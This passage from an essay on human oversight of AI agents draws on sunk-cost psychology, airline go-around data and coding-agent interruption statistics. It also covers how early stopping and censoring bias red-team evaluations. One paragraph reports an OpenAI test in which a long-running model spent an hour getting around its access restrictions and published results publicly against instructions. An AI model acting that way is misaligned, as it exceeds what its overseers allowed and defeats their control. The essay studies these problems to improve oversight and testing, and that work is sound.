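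Later research has nonetheless confirmed the basic effect. Across about 100 comparisons in studies up to 2013, people who had committed more money were about half a standard deviation more inclined to stay with what they had paid for. The effect was slightly smaller for continuing projects than for using something already bought. It faded with time for purchases, as it did at the theatre, but for projects it was larger when a long time passed between decisions.

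Knowing about the sunk cost effect doesn't seem to help people avoid it much. Familiarity with economics made no clear difference in the pooled results, and Arkes and Blumer found that students who had learned about sunk costs that semester chose no better than others. An employer probably can't rely on a training session to prevent the effect in overseers. However, these studies concern money, while overseers mostly invest time and effort. Many of the results for projects also mix sunk costs with other influences, such as being close to the finish.

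### Responsibility for the first decision

The approver might find it harder to abandon the migration because she launched it herself. The management scholar Barry Staw tested this idea in a 1976 experiment, "Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy", which Arkes and Blumer summarise. Business students who felt responsible for an investment that had gone badly put more money into the same option than students whose investment had gone well. Psychologists call putting more into a failing choice "escalation of commitment".

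If Staw was right, the person who launched an agent is a poor choice to decide whether to stop it. Arkes and Blumer's evidence on this is mixed. In their original plane story, which was about the reader's own company, 85% of students would have finished the plane. When the story was about a company called Acme instead, 64% would have. But putting the reader in charge also raised the share who would *start* a plane after the rival's launch, from 5% to 17%. Prior investment made a difference of 69 percentage points when the reader was in charge and 58 when the company was Acme, so personal involvement changed the sunk-cost effect itself rather little. In another comparison, it made no difference whether people had paid for a ski trip themselves or won it from a radio station.

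Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have also had mixed results. Białek and colleagues found no sign of the effect among 365 participants in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021). Participants instead invested more in projects that looked more promising. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw's claims about responsibility.

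The evidence that people are reluctant to abandon what they have paid for is therefore much stronger than the evidence that responsibility makes them more reluctant. A company may have good reasons to choose an approver who didn't start the migration, such as wanting a second opinion, but Staw's result alone is a weak reason.

### When stopping counts as doing something

People who learn that a project is going badly often feel they should do something about it. In *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, Feldman and Wong (2018) asked what happens when "doing something" means continuing. They adapted the radar story into two versions. In one, the project would end unless the manager acted to authorise the next budget. In the other, the company had already allocated the money, and the project would continue unless the manager acted to stop it.

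Participants rated their willingness to proceed from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, with 82 students in Hong Kong, the average was 57 when continuing was the action and 40 when stopping was the action. The gap was smaller in three further experiments, at roughly 9 to 11 points. Across all four, the difference was 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.53.

Two of the experiments included a neutral version that called neither option an action. Compared with that version, calling continuation an action raised people's final willingness to continue by about 8 points, while calling the stop an action lowered it by about 3. Neither difference was statistically clear. If the pattern is real, employers would do more to encourage stopping by making "continue" feel less like an action than by making "stop" feel more like one.

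A permission prompt may have this problem. The migration resumes only when the approver clicks "allow". If she has just seen something worrying, a prompt that also offered "stop and check the copy" would give her an active alternative to approving.

But the preference for action depends on an earlier bad result. Feldman and Wong built on an earlier study of two imaginary football coaches who both lost a match, one after changing his team and one after leaving it alone. Most people (78%) thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret. When they heard that both teams had also lost the previous match, only 31% thought so. An overseer who has seen no sign of trouble is probably like a coach with no previous loss, and would prefer to leave things alone.

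### Pilots who stick to the plan

Almost all of these experiments involve imaginary money, but airline crews also carry on when they should stop, even with their own lives at stake. *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) examined 37 accidents in which the US National Transportation Safety Board had identified the crew's behaviour as a cause. In 25 of them, the crew had made a poor tactical decision. Crews often continued with the original plan, such as a landing, after conditions had changed enough to make another course wiser.

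Orasanu and Martin suggest four reasons. The warning signs are ambiguous, especially when conditions worsen gradually. Crews underestimate the risk, often because the same gamble has paid off before. Safety competes with arriving on time, saving fuel or keeping the respect of other pilots. Crews under stress may not think through what will happen if they continue.

All four could apply to the approver. The agent has touched a table it had no obvious reason to use, but it did the same last week and nothing went wrong. Her company wants the migration finished tonight, and she hasn't worked out how an incomplete copy would affect customers. She may also trust the agent's checks too much, since *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct.

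Orasanu and Martin come close to claiming that having to justify a stop deters it. Rejecting a take-off or diverting to another airport has a cost, so the pilot needs to be able to defend the decision, which is harder when the signs are unclear. They offer this only as a hypothesis, and accident reports can't test it because they leave out the crews who pressed on in similar conditions and landed safely. Orasanu and Martin also warn against judging a decision by its outcome, because one aircraft may land safely in dangerous winds and the next may not.

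Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes reached a similar view in "Pressing the Approach" (2006), which drew on a NASA study of 19 airline accidents. They describe plan continuation bias, the tendency to keep to a plan as conditions change, as largely unconscious, and argue that most experienced pilots who knew only what those crews knew would have been vulnerable to the same errors. If so, removing the need to justify a change of plan would have a limited effect, because a crew that hasn't noticed that its plan no longer fits won't think about changing it.

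### Landings that pilots should break off

Airlines have rules about when to abandon a landing, and flight data recorders show whether crews follow them. If an aircraft is below a certain height and is still too fast, sinking too quickly or off its flight path, for instance, the approach is unstable. Most airlines then require the crew to go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and usually trying again. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) estimate that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those end in a go-around. Out of 10,000 approaches, then, about 400 are unstable, and crews land all but about 12 of them.

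A captain's right to go around (abandon a landing and climb away) is close to unconditional, because she needs no permission and no manager can overrule her in time. Company policy even obliges her to use it. The low rate of go-arounds therefore casts some doubt on the expectation that overseers will stop AI systems more often once they are free to do so.

To find out why crews continue, a research firm called the Presage Group ran an anonymous online survey that 2,340 pilots completed. Each pilot recalled a recent unstable approach and described what they had noticed, felt and discussed up to the moment they decided whether to land. About half had both gone around and continued to land in the previous five years, and the researchers chose at random which kind of event each of them would recall. The table compares the answers of pilots who recalled going around with those of pilots who recalled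 continuing to land.

| Pilots' answers | Recalled a go-around | Recalled continuing to land |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| The company would support a go-around (1 to 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Company pressure to land influenced the decision (1 to 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Pressure from peers influenced the decision (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| The company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
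| The company reprimands pilots for continuing an unstable approach | 50% | 45% |
| We should not have made the decision we did (1 to 6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

The clearest difference by far between pilots who continued an approach and those who went around was how dangerous the approach seemed to them before they decided. Those who continued mostly thought they could manage it. Few in either group expected trouble from their employer for going around, and both groups rated company pressure near the bottom of the scale. Pressure from other pilots, commercial pressure such as passengers' connections, and reluctance to deal with the demands of a go-around all mattered slightly more to those who continued.

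Random assignment makes the two groups of pilots similar, but not the events they recalled. Those who remembered going around reported more wind shear (sudden changes in wind) and poorer visibility, so some of the difference in perceived risk came from a difference in actual risk. The pilots also knew how each flight had ended. Both factors could make perception alone seem to matter more than it does.

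Colleagues may also affect whether people stop. Of the pilots who recalled a go-around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those who recalled continuing. The prompts may have led to the go-arounds, or worse conditions may have led to both. Pilots who continued were also more likely to say that the authority structure in the cockpit inhibited them from calling for a go-around. An approver working alone doesn't have to defer to anyone, but also has no colleague to point out that something looks wrong.

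Some of the pilots who continued disagreed with the rule. When the survey asked when they would personally go around, pilots said an aircraft should be on its flight path by about 800 feet, but that they could still correct its speed and rate of descent at about 500. The Foundation's guidance for poor visibility required everything to be stable by 1,000 feet. Blajev and Curtis concede that the existing criteria may call for go-arounds when the risk is very low, and a go-around has dangers of its own. Many of the 97% of crews who continued therefore broke the rule without making a dangerous choice, so the figure greatly overstates how often pilots continue when safety requires a go-around.

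Even so, continuing can be dangerous. An earlier Foundation study looked at 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off a runway and concluded that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. Many pilots who continued also said they regretted it, though people answering a safety survey may feel they should say that.

### Managers who didn't know

The Presage Group also surveyed airline managers, but few took an interest. About 880 people visited the questionnaire, 164 completed it, and 128 responses were usable. Only about a quarter of these managers estimated how often crews across the industry comply with go-around rules. Their average estimate was 20%, roughly seven times the true rate. Managers who estimated their own airline's rate put it at 34% on average, and those who cited their airline's flight data put it at 44%. Either the survey attracted unusually compliant airlines or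 many managers didn't know what was in their own records.

Some airlines also undermine the rule by the way they monitor it. Many flight-data programmes report an approach only when it breaks more than one criterion, although policy usually requires a go-around after a single breach. Crews may reasonably conclude that managers don't mind single breaches. On average, managers only narrowly agreed that they debriefed every crew that broke the rules.

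Blajev and Curtis call the result the "normalization of deviance". A crew breaks a rule, lands safely and hears nothing about it, so breaking the rule becomes ordinary. The same could happen to the reviewer at the refund company. If she lets a doubtful transcript pass and no customer complains, she learns that such transcripts are fine, whether or not they are. Her manager can't correct her without an independent check on what she let through. Most AI agents have no equivalent of a flight data recorder that compares every action with an agreed standard.

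A couple of airlines told the project, off the record, that their crews complied almost every time. If that is true, human psychology doesn't limit compliance to 3%. The report doesn't explain how those airlines did it, but they were presumably more attentive than the managers who couldn't estimate their own rate.

### Stopping work on the ground

Many industrial employers give every worker stop-work authority, a standing permission to halt a job that seems unsafe. Weber and colleagues (2018) held focus groups on what helps and hinders people in using it. The quotation in their title, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done", describes a problem that permission to stop can't remove, because the job still has to be done and somebody is waiting for it.

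Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) watched crews at work for three months and described the results in "Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?" The crews stopped often and easily when they could hand the job to another crew. This suggests that people find it easier to stop when stopping doesn't leave the work undone. Observation has an advantage over focus groups, where workers may describe dramatic confrontations over safety and forget the ordinary times they passed a job along.

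An AI overseer's choices differ in the same way. A reviewer who can pass a puzzling transcript to a senior colleague gives up little, while an approver alone on duty at midnight must either continue or leave the migration unfinished. But handing over a job is closer to withdrawal or escalation than to a halt, so the fact that those crews stopped easily doesn't show that they would have shut down a job nobody else could take on.

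### Interrupting a coding agent

Coding agents provide a more direct comparison, because their users can stop them at any time and usually don't have to justify doing so to anyone. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Users also trusted the agent with more as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

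Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent. Instead of approving each step, they let it work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it means users can stop approving each step without giving up oversight. However, a user who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt, so some of the increase in interruptions may only replace refusals. People who stay for 750 sessions also differ from those who give up after ten. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

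People interrupted mostly for practical reasons. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user was correcting the agent or supplying technical context it lacked. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had enough help already (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%). Anthropic does not list preventing harm among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it.

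This is good evidence that people will stop an agent when stopping is easy and the problem is obvious. It is much weaker evidence about whether they will stop one that seems to be doing well. Stopping a stuck agent also saves the user time, but stopping a productive one on a vague suspicion delays her work.

Independent data suggest that users more often wait for the agent to finish and then object. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected once the agent had finished in another 46%, for instance by correcting it or reporting that its code had failed. An AI model classified the users' responses, and developers who share their sessions publicly may not be typical, but these limitations are unlikely to explain a tenfold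 difference.

Waiting is sensible when turns are short. In Anthropic's data, half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and a user who waits that long to complain about a badly written function loses almost nothing. But Baumann and colleagues found that the longest turns, about one in 1,000, last almost an hour. A user who has learned from hundreds of short turns to let the agent finish may also wait while it deletes records.

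An agent can also interrupt itself. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues say that agents rarely ask. Both can be true, since users rarely interrupt as well. When an agent asks a question, the user does not have to break into work that is going smoothly, but an agent asks only about what it recognises as uncertain.

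The interruption rates of 5% and 9% date from before Anthropic made automated approval the default on several plans in August 2026. By then, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. For the growing number who see few prompts, interruption is now the main way to stop the agent, and they have to notice a problem without a prompt to alert them.

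### How much does having to justify a stop matter?

In the best-studied cases, fear of having to justify a stop explains little of why people carry on. Most pilots expected their company to support a go-around, and 4% to 7% of those in the table believed it would reprimand them for one. Yet crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches. Anthropic's 1,053 testers could deny a command without giving a reason, and most approved the dangerous command. Users of coding agents stop them freely, but largely for convenience.

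Removing the need for a justification might have only a modest effect. Suppose again that a missed stop does 19 times as much harm as a false one, so the approver's threshold for halting the agent is a 5% chance that something is wrong. Now suppose that having to write an explanation and getting a mark against her in the yearly appraisal make a false stop seem four times as bad to her. Her threshold rises to 4 / (4 + 19), or about 17%. Dropping both conditions would change her decision only when she puts the chance between 5% and 17%. She would still carry on if she saw no danger, like many of the pilots who continued, and would still halt the agent if she were fairly sure that something was wrong.

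Many of an overseer's decisions could fall within that range, though the number is unknown. An early hunch that something is wrong might justify a 10% suspicion, for example. Penalties may also be heavier in AI oversight than in aviation. Some workers in Zhang and colleagues' study felt pressure to keep going, and a contractor who fears losing her next assignment may set her threshold well above 17%.

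Other differences between pilots and AI overseers could make overseers either more or less likely to stop. A pilot has instruments that measure speed and height against fixed limits, years of practice at going around, and a second pilot beside her. An approver has few such limits and may never have practised a halt, which should make her more likely to press on. But a crew on approach has a minute or two to decide and dozens of other things to do, while an approver can usually leave a prompt unanswered until she has thought about it. The aviation evidence therefore shows that people can have the authority to stop, and even a duty to, and seldom do so, but we can't use it to estimate what share of an agent's harmful actions an overseer would let through.

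None of these studies compared people who had to justify a stop with otherwise similar people who did not. Researchers could make that comparison in an experiment like Anthropic's by having a randomly chosen half of the testers write a short explanation whenever they denied a command. They would also need to count denials of safe commands. Without such an experiment, it is reasonable to think that having to justify a stop deters some overseers, particularly those with insecure jobs, and that most missed stops have other causes.

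Blajev and Curtis recommend that airline managers follow up every approach that continues to an unstable landing, without punishing the crew. At the approver's company, the equivalent would be a conversation with her about why she let a doubtful command through. At present, she fills in a form only if she stops the agent.

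## What an evaluation loses when it ends early

The last premise in the case for an unconditional right is that a false stop usually does less harm than a missed one. This is easy to believe when an agent is about to do something irreversible to real customers, but harder when the interaction is an evaluation. If the red-teamer's chatbot explains how to poison a relative, nobody gets poisoned, because the relative is invented and the session exists to provoke such replies. Letting the session run too long therefore does the public little harm in most cases. Ending it too soon can do more, because the company may release a chatbot whose worst behaviour would have appeared in the remaining turns.

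### A session cut in half

Some invented figures show the size of the problem. Let the chance of a failure, meaning a harmful reply, be 0.5% per turn for turns 1 to 50 and 2% per turn for turns 51 to 100. The probability that a full session contains no failure at all is

0.995⁵⁰ × 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.778 × 0.364 = 0.283,

so 71.7% of full sessions show at least one. If testers always leave after turn 50, only 22.2% of sessions do. If half the sessions run to the end and half stop at turn 50, the figure is 46.9%.

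The chatbot is equally dangerous in all three cases. Suppose last year's model failed in 60% of sessions, all of them full length. A company that compared 46.9% with that 60% would conclude that its new chatbot was safer, when it is worse.

Statisticians call a session that stops at turn 50 without a failure "censored", because nobody knows whether it would have failed later. The 46.9% figure is too low because it counts every censored session as safe. Leaving those sessions out makes the figure too high, at 76.8%, because short sessions then count only if they failed.

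Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958. They wrote of "deaths", but *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* explains that a death can stand for any yes-or-no event, such as a relapse or a hospital discharge. Here it is a session's first failure. A session counts in the calculation for as long as it runs and then drops out. At each turn, the method takes the number of sessions still running (*n*) and the number that fail at that turn (*d*), and multiplies the results together:

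share still clean = product over all turns of (1 − *d*/*n*).

Of 1,000 sessions, 222 have failed by turn 50 and 778 are clean. A coin toss then decides which of the remaining testers go home, and 389 leave. Of the other 389 sessions, 247 fail and 142 finish clean. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share still clean at turn 100 is 0.778 × 142/389, or 28.4%. The estimated failure rate is therefore 71.6%, which matches the full-session figure apart from rounding. The estimate for the second half is less precise because it comes from 389 sessions instead of 778, but the early departures haven't biased the result.

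### Leaving because the conversation has turned alarming

That result depends on the coin toss. Under the condition that *Reporting of loss to follow-up information in randomised controlled trials* gives for medical patients, those who leave at any given time must have the same prospects as those who stay. A red-teamer who leaves because his shift is over probably meets this condition, but one who leaves because the chatbot has started to play along with the poisoning probably doesn't, since that conversation is more likely than most to end in a harmful reply. Distress is a good reason to leave, but it will often break the condition in the same way.

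Suppose that half of the 778 clean conversations have become alarming by turn 50. If every tester stayed, 350 of the 389 alarming conversations would fail by turn 100, and so would 145 of the 389 calm ones. The overall failure rate would still be 71.7%. The table shows what the team would find depending on which testers left.

| Who leaves after turn 50 | Sessions that show a failure | Kaplan-Meier estimate |
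|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Half the testers, at random | 46.9% | 71.7% |
| Everyone in an alarming conversation | 36.7% | 51.2% |
| Everyone in a calm conversation | 57.2% | 92.2% |

When testers end alarming conversations early, the Kaplan-Meier method makes the chatbot look much safer than it is, because it assumes that those conversations would have gone like the calm ones. The chatbot looks less safe than it is if testers get bored and quit calm conversations instead.

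Conversations give warning of failure. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, tested whether nine language models would abandon a correct answer under up to eight rounds of pushback. They built a simple statistical monitor that raised an alert when it predicted a failure within the next two rounds. They tried it on 140 conversations set aside for testing, of which 88 ended in failure. The monitor gave advance warning in 76% of those 88 and raised a false alarm in 19% of the other 52. A tester who sensed failure as accurately as the monitor, and ended the conversation each time, would have cut short about 77 conversations, 67 of which were heading for failure. About 21 of the remaining 63 would have failed, so the tester would have recorded a failure rate of 33% when the true rate was 63%.

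Medical researchers worry about the same thing. A melanoma trial compared giving the drug pembrolizumab both before and after surgery with giving it only afterwards. *Neoadjuvant followed by adjuvant pembrolizumab in melanoma* estimates that 17.5% of patients in the first group had dropped out of the analysis within six months, compared with 11.9% in the second. If the frailest patients left because of side effects, giving the drug before and after surgery would look better than it was. The paper can't show that this happened, because nobody knows how the missing patients would have fared.

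*Survival Analysis Part IV* warns that this kind of censoring is hard to detect, and suggests repeating the analysis under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about the people who left. In the example with alarming conversations, the failure rate would be 36.7% if none of the abandoned sessions had gone on to fail and 75.6% if all of them had. The true rate lies in that range, but the range is wide enough to fit almost any view of the chatbot. If only 20 of the 1,000 testers had left, the range would be two percentage points wide and the problem would hardly matter.

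A team can do better if it knows which conversations had become alarming and some testers stayed in them. Say 311 of the 389 testers in alarming conversations leave and 78 stay. The team then counts each of the 78 remaining sessions five times, once for itself and four times for the sessions that ended early. About 70 of the 78 fail, which counts as 350, the correct number. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes this method, called inverse probability of censoring weighting, for patients who leave a study because their treatment isn't working. The method fails if every tester in an alarming conversation uses his right to leave, because the team then has no completed sessions to weight.

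### Do failures come late?

The worked session is based on the assumption that the chatbot becomes four times as likely to fail after turn 50. If the risk stayed level or fell, the evaluation would lose less by ending early.

AI companies have reported that long conversations can weaken safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly direct a suicidal user to a hotline at first, then give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. The weakness is at least partly fixable. OpenAI later reported that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI was still working on risks that emerge gradually when it published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

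*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports the longest controlled conversations. One copy of a model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, and another copy replied. Across three fairly small models and two requests, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. By the sixth reply, the share was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%. A single automated classifier judged every reply, and two requests are too few to say how common such declines are.

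Salmani and Lewis conclude that evaluations need to be longer, which is fair if the alternative is a single question. But their results also show that models often fail early. At least 39% of conversations had produced an unsafe reply by the sixth reply, compared with 3% in the worked session. The red-teamer has completed 60 turns, so his session is already longer than their longest conversations. If his chatbot behaved like their models, it would very probably have failed long ago, and his last 40 turns would reveal little more about whether it can fail.

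Failures came sooner still in *TAF-MED* (2026), which tested models on 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who wanted to treat themselves. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later turned unsafe, about seven in eight of them at the second turn. In the conversations that Li, Krishnan and Padman set aside, failures came after an average of 5.7 rounds. All of these failures came after a one-question test would have ended, but they were not otherwise late.

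There may be no general pattern in how the risk of failure changes during an interaction. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 trials in which an agent could take a small reward at once or wait up to 20 steps for a larger one. Taking the small reward counted as a failure, and 17.6% of agents took it. For some models the risk was almost the same at every step, while for others it was highest at the start or had two peaks. The task was artificial and the models were mostly small or old, but it would be unwise to assume that a new model's risk rises steadily.

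The best evidence for late failures concerns agents that work for hours. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, the model spent an hour looking for a way past the restrictions on its access to outside systems. It found one and published its results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. Earlier models had given up. An overseer who ended that run after 45 minutes would have recorded no breach.

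OpenAI's existing tests had missed this and other unwanted behaviour, and the company now recommends that evaluations reflect how long a model will run in real use. It doesn't say how often such failures happen or how long they usually take to appear. The hour-long search suggests that persistence itself can create opportunities for failure, which a short test can't measure. Cutting a chatbot session from 100 turns to 60 may lose little if a red-teamer is applying constant pressure, but a short test of a long-running agent may miss the most serious behaviour. The team can't tell how much a shorter test would miss unless it runs at least some sessions to their full length.

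### Stopping once the result looks clear

A tester can also distort an evaluation by letting the results so far decide when it ends. Statisticians call this optional stopping. Imagine that a chatbot fails in 5% of sessions. The red-teamer runs one session after another until he sees a failure, then divides the number of failures (one) by the number of sessions. He might report one in 3 or one in 40. If *p* is the true rate, his report will on average be

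*p*/(1 − *p*) × ln(1/*p*),

which comes to 15.8%, more than three times the truth.

The opposite habit is more dangerous. If he plans to stop after 20 clean sessions and call the chatbot safe, he will do so 36% of the time.

The exaggeration comes as much from how the tester reports the result as from when he stops. If 100 testers each stopped at their first failure, they would find 100 failures in about 2,000 sessions, and the team could combine these totals to get the correct failure rate of 5%. The team would get the rate wrong only if it averaged the testers' separate percentages or relied on a single tester.

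An evaluation that stops a session at its first failure can still record whether a failure occurred, but it misses what the chatbot does next. In *TAF-MED*, 495 of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second turn were safe again at the third.

The simplest way to prevent optional stopping is to fix the rule in advance, such as 20 sessions of 100 turns whatever happens, but this can be wasteful. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a more flexible rule developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The rule ends a test once the estimate of the model's score is precise enough, whether the score is good or bad. In nine trial evaluations, each of which put about 200 questions to a model ten times, the rule would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the roughly 2,000 planned attempts in each evaluation and changed the scores by an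 average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These savings show that some evaluations run much longer than necessary, but they are less informative about rare dangers. Pilditch recognises that a test may end before a rare event has had a chance to occur, so the rule requires five times the precision when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. The lowest score in the nine evaluations was about 5%, so none of them triggered that safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately. The rule also works best when the team can shuffle the questions, but it can't shuffle the turns of a conversation.

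Other methods let the tester check the results as often as he likes and stop at any time. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals and significance tests lose their guarantees if he does that. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the newer methods as a bet. The tester starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the chatbot fails in no more than 5% of sessions. Every failure multiplies his money by 4, and every clean session multiplies it by 0.842. The bet is fair if the true failure rate is exactly 5%, because 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 ≈ 1.

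If the claim is true, the bet is a fair game, and the chance that the tester's dollar ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however long he plays. He can therefore stop and reject the claim as soon as it does, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim. Three failures in the first nine sessions would be enough, because they would turn the dollar into about $23 (4³ × 0.842⁶). *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that this kind of bet is essentially the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s.

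A tester who is free to stop at any time generally needs stronger evidence. Four failures in 20 sessions would satisfy an ordinary test planned for exactly 20 sessions, but would leave the bettor with only about $16.

A developer can use the same approach to decide when it has tested enough to release a system. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, put an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. They build on the Good-Turing estimate. If 1,000 sessions have turned up 12 kinds of failure exactly once each, that estimate puts the chance of a new kind in the next session at roughly 12 in 1,000. The new limit holds whenever the developer chooses to stop. On a collection of real coding sessions, it was also tighter than a standard Good-Turing limit that lacks this guarantee.

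However, these methods make it safe to stop only between sessions. If every tester leaves at turn 50, the developer gets a valid limit on new failures in 50-turn sessions but learns nothing about later turns. The basic version of the method also assumes that test sessions resemble real users' tasks, but red-teamers deliberately make their sessions unusual. An extension can correct for a different mix of tasks only if the developer knows how the mix differs.

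### Medical trials that stopped early

Medicine has the longest experience of stopping tests early, and its statisticians still disagree about how much damage this does. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 similar trials that did not, across 63 medical questions. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early. If the other trials found that a drug cut the risk by 20%, the ones that stopped early would typically find a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the trials that hadn't stopped early showed no statistically significant benefit.

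A formal stopping rule didn't seem to protect against this once Bassler and colleagues had allowed for trial size. The large discrepancies occurred in smaller trials, those with fewer than 500 events such as deaths or heart attacks.

Several statisticians objected in letters to the journal, published as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry and colleagues argued that sorting trials by whether they stopped early amounts to sorting them by their results, like waiting to see which patients recover and then assigning them to the treatment group. Steven Goodman and colleagues called the difference "both predictable and uninformative". They argued that estimates from trials with early stopping rules have negligible bias on average, and that leaving out the trials that stopped early would distort the evidence. The 100 testers illustrate this argument, since the pooled count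 is right even though each tester's percentage is unreliable.

Susan Ellenberg and colleagues agreed that a trial stopped early because a treatment appears to work tends to exaggerate the benefit, but they thought the exaggeration was modest and that existing methods could correct it. They also pointed out that continuing a trial can harm patients. If a treatment clearly saves lives, keeping half the patients on the inferior one to get a more exact figure is hard to defend.

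Bassler's team replied that the ratio was still 0.85 when they compared the trials that stopped early with all the trials, including those 91. They also doubted that researchers would make the corrections. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, an earlier review by Montori, Devereaux and colleagues (2005), gives that doubt some support. It found that 129 of 143 such trials had not reported an analysis adjusted for the early stop.

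A simulation's designers know the true effect, so they can avoid the argument about which trials to compare. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials. In typical trials that stopped early, the true reduction in risk was about two-thirds of the reduction observed, though the exaggeration was small in large trials. In fewer than 1% of the trials that stopped early, the treatment appeared beneficial but was actually harmful.

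Goodman and colleagues are right that early stopping needn't mislead a reader who can pool many trials. But a company deciding whether to release a chatbot often has only one evaluation of it, perhaps with a dozen failures. Liu and Garrison estimate that a trial needs about 250 events to keep the exaggeration below five percentage points. Their estimate applies to the drugs they modelled, not to chatbots, but a dozen failures would be very few by any similar standard. Bassler's warning therefore seems more relevant to AI evaluations than the statisticians' reassurance.

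The result that prompted the stop also matters. A team that stops because the chatbot looks dangerous will tend to overstate the danger, but it can correct that with more testing before release. If the team stops because the chatbot looks safe, it may not test it again.

### Who decides that a trial is over

Large medical trials often separate a participant's right to leave from the decision to end the trial. An independent data monitoring committee examines the results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, as King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains. The sponsor makes the final decision. According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, the committee is often the only group that can see which treatment is doing better during the trial.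 The doctors treating the patients don't know the results, so good results can't lead them to stop early.

An evaluation team can let the red-teamer leave when he likes while somebody else decides whether the evaluation has enough sessions, using a rule the team wrote beforehand. Giving that decision to an outsider would also help if the developer wanted to end a test that was going badly. But the red-teamer reads every reply, so his decision to leave may still depend on the results.

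The team should also publish how the evaluation ended. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, recommends that researchers state why a trial stopped early and who made the decision. It distinguishes trials that reached a planned date or number of patients, where stopping is unlikely to bias the results, from trials that stopped because of what the data showed. Readers need the same information to interpret an AI evaluation. If twelve of 40 sessions ended early, for example, they need to know whether all twelve ended because the building closed or nine of them ended after the chatbot began to cooperate.

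### Handing the session to someone else

The evaluation loses much less if the red-teamer can leave without ending the session. In the worked example, a session that has shown no failure by turn 60 has a 55% chance of showing one in its last 40 turns. If he leaves and nobody resumes the session, the team loses that chance. A colleague who resumes the saved conversation has the same 55% chance of finding a failure in 40 turns, whereas a new session would need about 78.

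Resuming a chatbot session is technically easy, because the chatbot usually works from the text of the conversation so far. Salmani and Lewis also branched their conversations by generating two alternative responses after each message, which produced 2,048 different conversations from a single opening. The evaluation team could continue the session from turn 60 in ten different ways. It shouldn't count these as ten separate sessions, since they all share the same 60 turns, but it might learn more from them than the original tester would have by continuing.

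Replacing the tester can affect the result, though. Li, Krishnan and Padman found that an abrupt change from one user message to the next greatly increased the risk of failure, while gradual change over a conversation seemed to reduce it. A colleague with a different style might cause a failure that the first tester would never have seen, or lose a line of questioning that was about to succeed. Notes from the first tester would help, if he is willing to write them. A language model could also take over, as in Salmani and Lewis's experiment. That would spare a second person the upsetting material, though a model may miss approaches that a skilled human would try.

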